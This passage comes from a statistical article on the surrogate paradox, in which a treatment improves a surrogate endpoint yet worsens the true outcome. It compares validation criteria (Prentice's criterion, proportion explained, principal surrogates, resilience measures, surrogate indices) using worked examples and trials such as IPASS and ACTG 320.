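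The failure can even look like a direct effect of the drug on survival. In a trial in this population, 97.2% of untreated patients with a poor surrogate value would survive, compared with only 9.8% of treated patients with a poor value. The drug affects survival only through the surrogate, but these figures could easily lead investigators to conclude that it is poisonous. The survival rates differ because the drug gives nearly everyone in the larger group a good value, so nine in ten of the treated patients who still have a poor value belong to the group that cannot survive without a good one.

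### What surrogate data alone can reveal

A randomised trial that measures only the surrogate can test distributional monotonicity in the whole population. The investigators compare the share of people in each arm who are above each level of the surrogate. In VanderWeele's example, a trial with 100 people per arm would almost certainly detect the fall from 30% to 10% at the top level. A fall in a very high or very low range, which few people reach, would take a much larger trial to detect.

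A clear difference in the surrogate's spread between the arms also shows that people responded differently to the treatment, because adding the same amount to everyone's surrogate would leave the spread unchanged. In VanderWeele's example, the variance falls from 0.81 to 0.20. But an unchanged spread doesn't show that everyone responded alike, because some people's gains and others' losses can leave it the same.

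Investigators can repeat these comparisons within groups defined by age, sex or any other factor measured before treatment. They cannot do so for an unmeasured factor, so a surrogate trial of Chen and colleagues' drug would look like a clear success.

Even so, such a trial would put an upper limit on the possible harm. Any patients the drug moved from a good value to a poor one must be among the 7% of the treated arm with poor values. If a good value never harms anyone and the drug has no direct effect on survival, the drug cannot lower survival by more than seven percentage points, and the actual loss is 4.9 points. If 99.5% of treated patients had a good value, the limit would be half a point. This version of the paradox is therefore most worrying when many treated patients still have poor surrogate values.

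For surrogates that change quickly, such as blood pressure, investigators can also run a crossover trial, in which each patient takes the drug and a placebo in turn. Repeating the cycle several times helps to separate patients whose surrogate worsens because of the drug from those in whom it worsens by chance. This design won't work for surrogates that don't return to their earlier state between periods, such as tumour size or arterial scarring.

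### Treatments that help some patients and harm others

Antiarrhythmic drugs can provoke irregular beats in a minority of patients, so a treatment can have opposite effects on a surrogate in different patients. The IPASS cancer trial, published in 2009, is a clearer case. It compared the drug gefitinib with chemotherapy in 1,217 East Asian patients with advanced lung cancer who had never smoked or had smoked little. Its main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, which is a common surrogate for overall survival.

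Over the whole trial, the rate of progression or death was 26% lower on gefitinib than on chemotherapy. After a year, about 25% of patients on gefitinib were alive without progression, compared with 7% on chemotherapy. In the first months, however, patients on gefitinib were more likely to have progressed. The progression-free survival curves crossed, so distributional monotonicity failed in the trial as a whole.

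Genetic tests of the tumours explained why. Gefitinib blocks a growth-signalling protein called EGFR, and some tumours have a mutation in the EGFR gene that makes them depend on that protein. Among patients with the mutation, gefitinib roughly halved the rate of progression or death compared with chemotherapy. Among those without it, gefitinib almost tripled the rate. The average result favoured gefitinib partly because the investigators had recruited patients likely to have the mutation. In a population where few tumours carried it, the average would have favoured chemotherapy.

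Overall survival was similar in the two arms of IPASS, so the trial is not an example of the full paradox. Many patients switched to other treatments once their cancer progressed, which would have reduced any difference in survival. It is hard to find a real treatment that raised a surrogate on average and lowered the true outcome purely because patients responded in opposite ways. A drug's effect varies in size much more often than in direction, and many reported subgroup reversals are due to chance. This route to the paradox therefore has weaker support from actual cases than direct effects do, although a reversal in an unmeasured group would be hard to recognise.

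Once researchers know which characteristic matters, they can judge the surrogate separately in each group. *Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect* (2022) develops a method for this. It advises against replacing the true outcome for everyone when the surrogate captures most of the treatment's effect in some patients but little of it in others. This advice would not rule out Chen and colleagues' surrogate, which captures the whole effect in both groups. If someone had measured U, however, separate results would still reveal the danger by showing that the surrogate falls by 19 percentage points in the patients whose survival depends on it.

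## Why the usual tests of a good surrogate do not exclude the paradox

Statisticians had developed several criteria for a good surrogate before anyone named the surrogate paradox. Chen and colleagues introduced the paradox partly to show that surrogates meeting those criteria could still give the wrong sign for the treatment's effect on the true outcome. VanderWeele's three-level example, in which the treatment raises the surrogate's mean but reduces good outcomes by 13 per hundred people, meets all four criteria below.

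### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a variable should count as a surrogate only if a test for any effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. To make this checkable, he required that the outcome not depend on the treatment once we know the surrogate:

P(Y | A, S) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. Prentice wrote the condition for outcomes that occur over time, such as death, and the formula is the simpler version for an outcome measured once.

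One of his examples was breast cancer screening, where investigators hoped to count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The criterion requires that screening make no difference to the death rate among women diagnosed with advanced cancer, or among women without that diagnosis. This makes "advanced" hard to define, because a definition that is too narrow leaves out cancers that will still kill women, while one that is too broad includes cancers that are less deadly when screening finds them.

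When the criterion holds in a randomised trial, the average outcome in each arm is

E(Y | A=a) = Σₛ E(Y | s) P(s | a)

If the treatment does not change the distribution of the surrogate, the right-hand side is the same in both arms, so the treatment has no average effect on the outcome. Any effect on the outcome must therefore come with an effect on the surrogate. But people who use surrogates usually reason in the other direction, from an effect on the surrogate to an effect on the outcome. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that the criterion alone does not justify this inference.

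Prentice knew that a treatment might change the surrogate in ways whose effects on the true outcome cancel out exactly, and he excluded such treatments by assumption. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives an artificial example with three surrogate levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the true outcome. Without treatment, 10%, 60% and 30% of patients are at these levels. The treatment moves people away from the middle level, and the shares become 30%, 20% and 50%. In both arms, 56% of patients have the true outcome.

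Prentice thought it would usually be harmless to exclude cases where gains and losses cancel exactly, though the exclusion needed justifying from knowledge of how the outcome depends on the surrogate. This does not exclude VanderWeele's example, because the treatment's losses at the top of the surrogate scale outweigh its gains at the bottom. Prentice's criterion holds exactly in the example, since the chance of a good outcome at each level of the surrogate is the same with and without treatment. The criterion is enough for the first step in the proof of VanderWeele's theorem, but the second step also needs distributional monotonicity, which the criterion does not require.

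A surrogate with only two levels has no middle level from which people can move in both directions, and the multiplication rule for binary surrogates applies. In that case, if Prentice's criterion holds and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, a treatment that improves the surrogate on average must also improve the true outcome on average.

In Chen and colleagues' example, the surrogate has two levels and the drug's effect on survival has the wrong sign, so the example must fail the criterion even though the surrogate is strong. The drug and the background factor U both affect the surrogate, which makes it a collider. Among patients with the same surrogate value, taking the drug is therefore associated with U, which affects survival.

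Prentice's test would therefore reject a surrogate that carries the drug's whole effect and accept VanderWeele's, although both give the wrong sign.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Prentice's criterion is difficult to confirm because it requires a difference to be zero. A trial may find no difference because it has too few patients to detect one. Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005) stress in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* that failing to reject the criterion does not validate a surrogate.

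Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. Let τ be the estimated effect of the treatment on the outcome and τ* the estimate after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

PE = 1 − τ*/τ

A surrogate that meets Prentice's criterion has τ* = 0 and so explains 100% of the treatment effect. Freedman and colleagues suggested asking for convincing evidence that the proportion explained is at least 50% or 75%.

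Freedman and colleagues tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men with high cholesterol. The drug's estimated effect on heart attacks and coronary deaths, in log odds, was −0.261 before adjustment for cholesterol at one year and −0.131 after, so cholesterol explained about half of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%, which they called too wide to be useful.

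This imprecision is typical. Freedman and colleagues calculated that, even if a surrogate explains the whole treatment effect, a trial in which that effect is twice its standard error has at most a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. If the effect is four times its standard error, the chance rises to at most 92%. But Buyse and Molenberghs point out that trials rarely estimate the effect on the true outcome that precisely, and that researchers would have little need for a surrogate if they did.

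A larger trial would not solve the other problem. In VanderWeele's example, adjusting for the three surrogate levels reduces the treatment's effect from −0.13 to zero, so

PE = 1 − 0/(−0.13) = 100%

The surrogate explains all of the effect, and the effect is harmful. Dividing one effect by another removes the sign that a decision-maker needs.

The result also depends on how the analyst enters the surrogate. If the levels go into a linear regression as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, instead of as separate categories, the proportion explained is about −113%. In a linear model it equals

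(slope of Y on S within the arms) × (effect of A on S) / (effect of A on Y)

The proportion is negative whenever the slope is positive and the treatment raises the surrogate but lowers the outcome. In Pearl's example of a harmful direct effect, the slope is 0.5 and the total effect is −0.3, which gives a proportion of −167%. Buyse and Molenberghs consider it a defect that the proportion can fall outside 0 to 100%, but a clearly negative value is a useful warning. In VanderWeele's example, however, the more accurate model does not give a clearly negative value, so the warning is lost.

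The measure can also undervalue a surrogate that gives the correct sign. In the earlier example, S is a noisy proxy for a mediator that carries the treatment's whole benefit. Adjusting for S reduces the treatment effect only from 0.5 to 0.25, so the proportion explained is just 50%. Cholesterol's 50% in the cholestyramine trial may be partly due to such noise, since a single measurement is an imperfect guide to a man's cholesterol over seven years.

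In Chen and colleagues' example, the drug appears to lower survival by 87 percentage points among patients with a poor surrogate value and to raise it by 0.7 points among those with a good one, so no single adjusted effect describes the data. Freedman and colleagues recommend testing for such an interaction first, and their procedure would reject the surrogate at that step.

### The proportion mediated

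Adjusting for a variable measured after treatment can mix up effects that pass through the surrogate with differences due to U. Natural direct and indirect effects keep them apart by definition. They use the outcome Y(a, s) that a person would have under treatment a with the surrogate set to s:

Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, S(0)) − Y(0, S(0))]
Natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, S(1)) − Y(1, S(0))]

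The direct effect compares treatment with no treatment while each person keeps the surrogate value they would have had untreated. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when everyone is treated and their surrogate moves from its untreated value to its treated one. The two add up to the total effect, and the proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total.

In VanderWeele's example, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so the direct effect is zero, the indirect effect equals the total effect of −0.13, and the proportion mediated is 100%. Reporting the indirect effect itself, rather than only the proportion mediated, would show that the treatment does harm through the surrogate.

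Chen and colleagues' drug also has a true proportion mediated of 100%, but estimating it requires knowing U. The usual formula assumes that S and Y have no unmeasured common cause. For this population, it gives an indirect benefit of 55 percentage points and a direct harm of 60. The drug actually has an indirect harm of 4.9 points and no direct effect.

Some statisticians also object that the definition relies on imagining that someone could set a biomarker to a chosen value, which may be implausible (Wolfson and Henn, 2014, *Hard, harder, hardest*). No trial can observe Y(1, S(0)) in a person whose surrogate responds to treatment, because that person would have to be treated and yet keep the untreated surrogate value.

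### Principal surrogates

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a criterion that avoids setting the surrogate to any value. They sorted people into groups, called principal strata, by the pair S(0) and S(1), their surrogate values without and with the treatment. Treatment does not change a person's group, so comparing treated and untreated people within a group is as fair as comparing them within an age band.

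A principal surrogate is one for which the treatment has no average effect on the outcome in any group whose surrogate it leaves unchanged:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s] = 0 for every s

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, call this requirement causal necessity, because treatment can then affect the outcome only where it affects the surrogate. Frangakis and Rubin also wanted the surrogate to predict outcomes well in a later study that measured only the surrogate.

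VanderWeele's surrogate meets the requirement because the 30% of people whose surrogate stays the same have the same chance of a good outcome with or without the treatment. The harm occurs among the 20% who drop from the top level to the middle, and the definition doesn't restrict what happens to them. Chen and colleagues' surrogate also meets the requirement, since a drug that works only through the surrogate cannot affect anyone whose surrogate it doesn't change.

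| | VanderWeele's example | Chen and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| Prentice's criterion | Met | Not met |
| Proportion explained | 100% | No single value |
| True proportion mediated | 100% | 100% |
| Principal surrogate | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on the surrogate's mean | +0.3 | +0.622 |
| Effect on the outcome | −0.13 | −0.049 |

A surrogate can also meet the definition when the drug has a harmful direct effect. If the drug raises everyone's surrogate, the unchanged groups are empty and the requirement holds automatically, however harmful the drug is. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72% on average, so the unchanged groups were probably small.

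### The repair by Gilbert and Hudgens

In 2008, Peter Gilbert and Michael Hudgens added a requirement about people whose surrogate changes. In Wolfson and Henn's two-sided version, the treatment must have some effect on the outcome wherever it changes the surrogate by more than a constant C, but the effect can go in either direction. The version that matters for the paradox requires that people whose surrogate rises do better on the outcome.

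Suppose the treatment raises the surrogate in a share p₊ of people, leaves it unchanged in p₀ and lowers it in p₋, and let e₊, e₀ and e₋ be its average effects on the outcome in these groups. Then

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = p₊e₊ + p₀e₀ + p₋e₋

Principal surrogacy makes e₀ zero, and the added requirement makes e₊ positive. If the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate, p₋ is also zero, so the total is p₊e₊. This is positive as long as the treatment raises the surrogate in some people.

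This requirement is an improvement because it concerns the treatment's effect on these people, so a misleading association cannot satisfy it. A harmful direct effect large enough to outweigh the benefit of a better surrogate would make e₊ negative and violate the requirement. A surrogate associated with the outcome only through U would also violate it if raising the surrogate did not benefit patients.

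But the repair works only if p₋ is zero. In VanderWeele's example, people whose surrogate rises gain, but the losses of those whose surrogate falls outweigh these gains. Adding a requirement that people do worse when their surrogate falls would not help, because in this example they already do.

The assumption that no individual's surrogate falls also matters in Ma and colleagues' work on the individual paradox. Of the existing criteria they examined, only the criterion of a strong binary surrogate excluded this paradox. A drug that works only through such a surrogate cannot harm anyone if it never turns a good surrogate value into a poor one and a good value never harms anyone.

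### Why nobody can see the groups

A trial reveals S(0) for untreated people and S(1) for treated ones, but never both for the same person. In VanderWeele's example, 80% of treated people are at level 1. Treatment raised 62.5% of these people from level 0, lowered 25% from level 2 and left the rest unchanged, but the trial's data cannot distinguish them. The data also do not determine the sizes of these groups, because the same surrogate results in each arm could arise if the treatment lowered the surrogate in anywhere from 20% to 40% of all people in the trial.

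Researchers can learn more when a biomarker has the same value in everyone on placebo, a case Wolfson and Henn discuss. A vaccine trial may come close to this if nobody has antibodies to the virus before vaccination. S(0) is then zero for everyone, so a vaccinated person's antibody level shows which group they belong to. Researchers still don't know how strongly an unvaccinated person would have responded to the vaccine. To find out, the statistician Dean Follmann suggested in 2006 that uninfected placebo patients be vaccinated at the end of the trial. This requires assuming that they respond then as they would have at the start.

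Another common simplifying assumption is that the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate. This rules out some combinations of S(0) and S(1), but it also assumes that one of the three routes to the paradox is absent. Surrogate data would refute the assumption in VanderWeele's example, but in Chen and colleagues' example they would do so only if someone had also measured U.

Statisticians disagree about how useful such groups are. At the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen discussed the effect of an HIV vaccine on the amount of virus in people who would become infected whether or not they were vaccinated. He objected that nobody knows who these people are, in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that he and his colleagues had made such an effect the main analysis of a major vaccine trial, and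 that it suited a vaccine less likely to prevent infection than to help in some other way. Both points can be right, because an effect in an unidentifiable group may answer a scientific question about a vaccine without helping a doctor decide whom to vaccinate.

### Should a surrogate work for treatments nobody has tried?

Pearl argued that a surrogate must do more than predict the outcome well within one trial, because researchers want to use it where they have not measured the outcome. A good surrogate should therefore still predict the outcome when something other than the trial's treatment changes the surrogate.

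Suppose that PSA tracked tumour size perfectly in trials of chemotherapy, and that chemotherapy affected survival only by shrinking tumours. PSA would then meet Prentice's criterion and explain 100% of the effect of chemotherapy on survival. But the same fall in PSA on finasteride would not mean that the tumour had shrunk as much, and researchers could not have learned this from the chemotherapy trials.

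VanderWeele replied that the usefulness of a surrogate depends on time and context. PSA could be a good guide for choosing between two chemotherapies even though it fails for finasteride, and a surrogate that works for today's drugs may not work for a new class.

Prentice had taken a similar view in 1989. He defined a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared and thought a universal surrogate was impractical. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but hardly when comparing cholesterol drugs. Even so, he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, important improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol had not produced the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

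VanderWeele's position is more practical for drugs that share a mechanism, since requiring surrogates to be universally valid would exclude almost all those in use. But developers who want to test a new mechanism are in the situation Pearl described. Even his standard would not fully protect them, because a new drug can do harm by some other route even if the surrogate affects the outcome in the same way no matter what changes it.

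### Which criterion suits which purpose

Prentice's criterion is best suited to ruling treatments out. If it holds for a new drug that leaves the surrogate's whole distribution unchanged, developers can conclude that the drug has no average effect on the outcome. Manyara and colleagues consider the criterion conceptually important but of limited practical use, which is fair because it is hard to confirm.

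Researchers can predict the effect of a known drug in a new group of patients even when Prentice's criterion is violated. Baker and colleagues explain that researchers need only know how the outcome depends on the surrogate in each arm, and that this can differ between the arms. The drug in the earlier example, whose toxic effect lowers survival by three percentage points at every surrogate level, violates the criterion. But if researchers have measured survival at each level in both arms of an earlier trial, they can use the surrogate results to correctly predict a gain of one life per hundred patients. The prediction can still fail if the new patients differ in U.

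Natural direct and indirect effects are the most informative measures of how a treatment works, provided investigators have measured the common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. They can show, for instance, whether a drug's benefit comes through the surrogate while a side effect offsets part of it. If so, a chemist might try to remove the side effect. Investigators should report both effects with their signs, because a percentage would hide an indirect harm. The proportion explained is a cruder substitute, and few trials are large enough to estimate it well.

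Principal strata are most useful in vaccine research, where the groups are easier to identify because the immune response does not occur without vaccination. When the necessary assumptions are doubtful, Wolfson and Henn recommend laboratory experiments and studies of mechanism instead.

None of the four criteria is designed to establish the sign of a new treatment's effect. For that purpose, *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) favours three questions from VanderWeele's paper about how plausible each of the three routes to the paradox is. If all three routes seem unlikely, more confidence in the surrogate is justified, but the answers rest on judgement about the disease and the treatment.

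## Judging the risk from one earlier study

Answering VanderWeele's three questions requires judgement about the disease and the drug. Data can help when an earlier trial measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and a new trial has measured only the surrogate. The earlier trial shows how the true outcome varies with the surrogate, with and without treatment, and the new trial shows how the treatment affects the surrogate. Several methods combine results from the two trials, and they differ mainly in how much they assume carries over from the earlier trial to the new one.

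### Conditions that use only observed data

Let f(s, a) be the average outcome among people in arm a whose surrogate value is s:

f(s, a) = E(Y | S = s, A = a)

Unlike the averages in VanderWeele's theorem, f does not involve the unmeasured factors U, so any trial that recorded S and Y can estimate it. Wu, He and Geng (2011), in *Sufficient conditions for concluding surrogacy based on observed data*, looked for conditions of this kind. In a randomised trial, three conditions together ensure that the treatment does not lower the average outcome:

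1. In at least one arm, f(s, a) never falls as s rises.
2. f(s, 1) ≥ f(s, 0) at every s, so treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value.
3. P(S > s | A=1) ≥ P(S > s | A=0) at every s, so the treatment shifts the surrogate's distribution upwards.

The proof takes the same two steps as that of VanderWeele's theorem, but without U. Suppose that f rises with s in the treated arm. Because of randomisation, the treatment's effect on the outcome is

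E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Σₛ f(s, 1) [P(s | 1) − P(s | 0)] + Σₛ [f(s, 1) − f(s, 0)] P(s | 0)

Conditions 1 and 3 make the first sum zero or positive. The second sum is an average of gaps between the arms, and condition 2 makes every gap zero or positive. If f rises only in the untreated arm, the same argument works with f(s, 0) in the first sum and P(s | 1) in the second.

For condition 1, Wu and colleagues require a stricter form of association between surrogate and outcome than a positive correlation. To see why, suppose that 50%, 90% and 80% of patients survive at the low, middle and high levels of a surrogate, and that a third of patients are at each level. The correlation is positive, but a drug that moved everyone from the middle level to the high one would improve the surrogate and reduce survival.

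The two main examples of the paradox fail different conditions. VanderWeele's three-level surrogate meets the first two but fails the third, because the treatment cuts the share of people at the top level from 30% to 10%. Chen and colleagues' drug, which worsens the surrogate in patients whose survival depends on a good value, meets the first and third but fails the second. Among patients with a poor surrogate value, average survival is about 0.10 with the drug and 0.97 without it.

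Wu and colleagues describe their work partly as a way to strengthen Prentice's criterion, which guarantees condition 2 but not the other two. Even together, the three conditions rule out only a harmful average effect. Ma and colleagues give an example in which conditions 1 and 2 hold and a beneficial treatment still harms some people.

### Bounding the effect on the outcome

Researchers who lack outcome data from treated patients cannot check condition 2, but they can work out the worst effect on the outcome that is compatible with the data they have. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* takes a similar approach to develop criteria that rule out the paradox.

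The reasoning is short for a strong surrogate with two levels and an outcome of 0 or 1. As before, let B be the effect on one person's outcome of having a good surrogate value instead of a poor one, and let δ be its average. The treatment's effect on the outcome is then

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[S(1) B] − E[S(0) B]

Since B is at most 1, patients who still have a poor surrogate value on treatment contribute at most P(S=0 | A=1) to δ, so E[S(1) B] is at least δ − P(S=0 | A=1).

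The term E[S(0) B] concerns people who have a good value without treatment. A good value cannot have gained them more than the outcome they actually have, so this term is at most P(S=1, Y=1 | A=0). Putting the two limits together,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] ≥ δ − [P(S=0 | A=1) + P(S=1, Y=1 | A=0)]

If δ is at least as large as the quantity in square brackets, the treatment cannot lower the outcome on average. In Chen and colleagues' example, 7.0% of treated patients have a poor value, and 30.2% of untreated patients have a good value and survive, so the threshold is 0.070 + 0.302 = 0.372. The surrogate's effect on survival is 0.301, which is below this threshold, so the data do not rule out the paradox.

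The example shows in what sense the criteria are "almost necessary". The new trial's surrogate results, the outcomes of untreated patients and the value of δ are compatible with a drug that lowers survival by 7.1 percentage points, but also with one that raises it by 2.6. Failing the criterion therefore doesn't prove harm, and no analysis of the same data could determine whether the drug helps or harms.

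The threshold is hard to reach when most people do well anyway. If 30% of untreated patients have a good surrogate value and 95% of those survive, a good value would have to raise survival by at least 28 percentage points across the whole population. Few surrogates in medicine have an effect that large on survival.

### Testing the conditions in the earlier study

When the earlier study did record outcomes in both arms, researchers can test Wu and colleagues' conditions directly. *SurrogateParadoxTest* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, contains three tests that the statisticians Emily Hsiao, Lu Tian and Layla Parast developed. The first checks whether the treatment shifts the surrogate's whole distribution upwards, the second whether average outcomes rise with the surrogate, and the third whether treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate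 value. None of the tests requires the relation between surrogate and outcome to follow a straight line or any other particular shape.

Such tests can easily detect a large violation. With 400 patients per arm, Chen and colleagues' drug would leave about 28 treated patients with a poor surrogate value, and only about three of them would survive. If instead 90% of those 28 survived, compared with 97% of similar untreated patients, the gap of seven percentage points would be only slightly larger than its standard error of nearly six. A study can therefore pass the tests because few of its patients have the surrogate values at which the treatment does harm.

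Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that passing the tests in an earlier study protects a new study from the paradox only if the relation between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same in both studies. They consider such an exact match unlikely.

One response is to borrow only part of that relation. For patients in whom the surrogate is strong, *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) assumes that all three conditions hold in both studies, and that untreated people with the same surrogate value have the same average outcome in both. In the equation above, the gaps between the arms then cannot be negative, so the treatment's effect is at least

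Σₛ f(s, 0) [P(s | 1) − P(s | 0)]

The earlier study supplies f(s, 0), and the new study supplies the rest. Results from untreated people are the safest to reuse because a new drug can't affect people who don't take it, although better background care or a different mix of patients can change the results. The calculation still assumes that the new drug does no harm at any given surrogate value. This assumption can't be checked in the new study, which has no outcome data.

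### Letting the new study differ from the old one

Hsiao and colleagues ask what happens if the relation between surrogate and outcome in the new study is "not too far away" from the old one. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Use the earlier study to estimate a curve of average outcome against surrogate value in each arm.
2. Draw a random new curve for each arm, centred on the estimated one.
3. Read off a predicted outcome for every person in the new study from the new curve for their arm, and subtract the untreated average from the treated average.
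4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 500.

The resilience probability is the share of repetitions in which the predicted effect is negative. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the predicted effects, usually the tenth, so 90% of the repetitions give a larger effect. Despite the name, a high resilience probability is bad news. (One sentence in the paper's discussion has this the wrong way round.)

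The analyst must choose a family of random curves and decide how far the curves may stray. Hsiao and colleagues try polynomials, Fourier series (sums of sine and cosine waves), and Gaussian processes, which are smooth random curves with one setting for how far they stray and another for how quickly they bend.

The procedure was tested on simulated data in nine settings, with 400 people per arm in the earlier study and 200 in the new one. The true resilience probability ranged from about 1% to 52%, and the average estimate was never more than 1.3 percentage points off. When the wrong family of curves was used deliberately, the estimated probability was still within about five percentage points of the truth, but the bound could be far too optimistic. In one setting it was −0.77 when the true value was −3.32. Because the simulated new studies came from the same kind of random curves that the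 procedure uses, the results show that it computes what it should, but not that real treatments differ from one another in the way those curves do.

In one high-risk setting, the curves plotting outcome against surrogate for treated and untreated patients crossed, so treated patients had better outcomes than untreated patients at some surrogate values and worse outcomes at others. The simulated patients in the new study had surrogate values near the crossing. In the earlier study, treatment benefited both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate explained about half of the treatment effect. The chance of the paradox in the new study was still about 50%.

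The paper's real example uses two HIV trials, each of which compared three drugs with two. The surrogate is the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks and the outcome is the change in the amount of HIV in the blood. The earlier trial, ACTG 320, provided both measurements for 830 patients. The other, ACTG 193A, provided only CD4 counts, for 352 patients. The answer depends on the family of curves:

| Family of curves | Resilience probability | Resilience bound |
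|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.4% | 0.41 |
| Polynomial | 3.6% | 0.31 |
| Fourier series | 14.4% | −0.18 |

Hsiao and colleagues attribute the Fourier result to curves that oscillate rapidly, but their settings suggest a simpler explanation. In all three families the predicted effect is approximately normally distributed. Let m be its mean, which is the effect the new study would have if the curves had not changed, and let v be its standard deviation. Then

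resilience probability = Φ(−m/v)
resilience bound = m − 1.28v

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The Gaussian-process results imply that m is about 0.98 and v about 0.45.

In the Fourier analysis, each arm's curve could also move up or down as a whole, with a variance of 0.409. These shifts alone give v = √(0.409 + 0.409) = 0.90. With m = 0.98, the formulas then give the reported probability of 14% and the reported bound of −0.18, so the waves added almost nothing. The polynomial analysis used a variance of 0.082 for the same shifts. The two analyses therefore differ mainly in how far they let the curves move, and much less in their shape.

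In Pearl's linear model, f(s, 1) = α + βs, so shifting the whole treated curve up or down corresponds to changing the treatment's direct effect, α. The resilience probability in the HIV example therefore largely reflects how often the effect on the true outcome would change sign if the new treatment's direct effect differed from the old one's by a random amount of a given size. The procedure also shifts the untreated curve independently. This probably overstates the risk from sicker patients, who would lower both curves together and leave the difference between them much the same.

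The resilience set lists the settings for which the bound stays at or above zero. In the HIV example, the bound is positive as long as v is below about 0.76. A reader can then judge whether larger differences are plausible, much as epidemiologists ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a finding. A single earlier study contains no information about how much the curves vary between studies, so Hsiao and colleagues chose the settings themselves. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends the approach to several earlier trials.

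### Combining several short-term outcomes

A single surrogate misses any effects the treatment has through other routes. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues proposed combining many short-term outcomes into a "surrogate index" that predicts the long-term outcome. They applied it to earnings many years after an intervention, which researchers would otherwise have to wait to observe.

The method needs an experiment that recorded the treatment and the short-term outcomes, and an observational data set that recorded the same short-term outcomes and the long-term one. The observational data set need not record the treatment. Researchers use the observational data to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term ones, apply that prediction to everyone in the experiment, and compare the average prediction in the two arms.

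Suppose a person's long-term outcome is 0.5S₁ − 0.3S₂ plus noise, and a treatment raises S₁ by 1 and S₂ by 2. Anyone who looks only at S₁ will expect a gain of 0.5. The index correctly gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 because it includes S₂, which carries the harmful effect that bypasses S₁.

The comparison gives the true effect under three assumptions. Treatment must be randomised, or unconfounded after adjustment for the measured variables. The short-term outcomes must together satisfy Prentice's criterion, which means that once we know them, knowing the treatment does not help predict the long-term outcome. And the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in both data sets. In Athey and colleagues' application, no single short-term measure met the second assumption, but a combination did.

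Under these assumptions, the index gives the size and sign of the effect, even if better surrogate values don't go with better outcomes or the treatment doesn't shift the surrogate's whole distribution upwards. With a single surrogate, the index is the same as Joffe's calculation, described earlier under distributional monotonicity. It correctly gives −13 percentage points in VanderWeele's example, but it gives a gain of 0.6 points for Chen and colleagues' drug, which actually causes a loss of 4.9 points. Adding more short-term measures would correct that error only if they helped to distinguish patients who depend on a good surrogate value from those who don't.

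An index for torcetrapib that combined blood pressure and potassium with cholesterol would probably have looked less favourable than cholesterol alone. But someone would have had to choose those measurements in advance, and none of them was an obvious warning of the extra deaths from infection and cancer.

### Planning for the worst case

Liu and colleagues take a more cautious approach, based on the measure of utility described earlier, for which ignoring the surrogate scores zero. In the simplest version, researchers predict each person's effect on the outcome by multiplying the effect on the surrogate by a number b. Writing D for a person's effect on the surrogate and G for their effect on the outcome, the utility is

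2b × E[DG] − b² × E[D²]

A positive b can therefore help only if E[DG] is positive, meaning that gains on the surrogate tend to go with gains on the outcome in the same people. No trial can measure E[DG], because D × G expands into terms such as S(1) × Y(0), which multiplies a person's surrogate value with treatment by the same person's outcome without it, and no trial can observe both.

The same trial results can be consistent with a wide range of values for E[DG]. Suppose a trial finds that the surrogate and outcome each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 in both arms, and that treatment raises the average of each by 0.5. E[DG] is 0.25 if everyone gains exactly 0.5 on both, and 1.25 if people's treated and untreated values are unrelated. It can be as low as −0.75 if the people with unusually high surrogate values on treatment are those who would have unusually good outcomes without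 it, and the people with unusually high surrogate values without treatment are those who would have unusually good outcomes on it.

Liu and colleagues choose the b with the highest utility in the least favourable case. Setting b to zero always gives a utility of zero, so this choice never does worse than ignoring the surrogate, as long as the truth is among the cases considered. In the numerical example, the method sets b to zero because the data do not rule out a negative E[DG]. Information from before treatment, such as age or earlier test results, can narrow the range. If it predicts outcomes well in both arms, it shows part of how people's treated and untreated values are related.

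Simulations compared this cautious method with an analysis that makes the standard assumption that treated and untreated values are unrelated once baseline characteristics are known. When those characteristics were weakly informative, the standard analysis could produce a rule worse than ignoring the surrogate, while the cautious method kept b close to zero. When they were more informative, the standard analysis sometimes predicted better.

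Liu and colleagues also tried both methods on kidney trials. The surrogate was the 18-month change in glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, and the outcome was the two-year change. They learned b from each of three other trials and used it to predict the effect of a very-low-protein diet in MDRD-B, a trial of 255 patients. The effect estimated directly from MDRD-B was 1.66, with a standard error of 0.72.

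| Trial used to learn b | Treatment | Patients | Worst-case prediction | Prediction assuming unrelated values |
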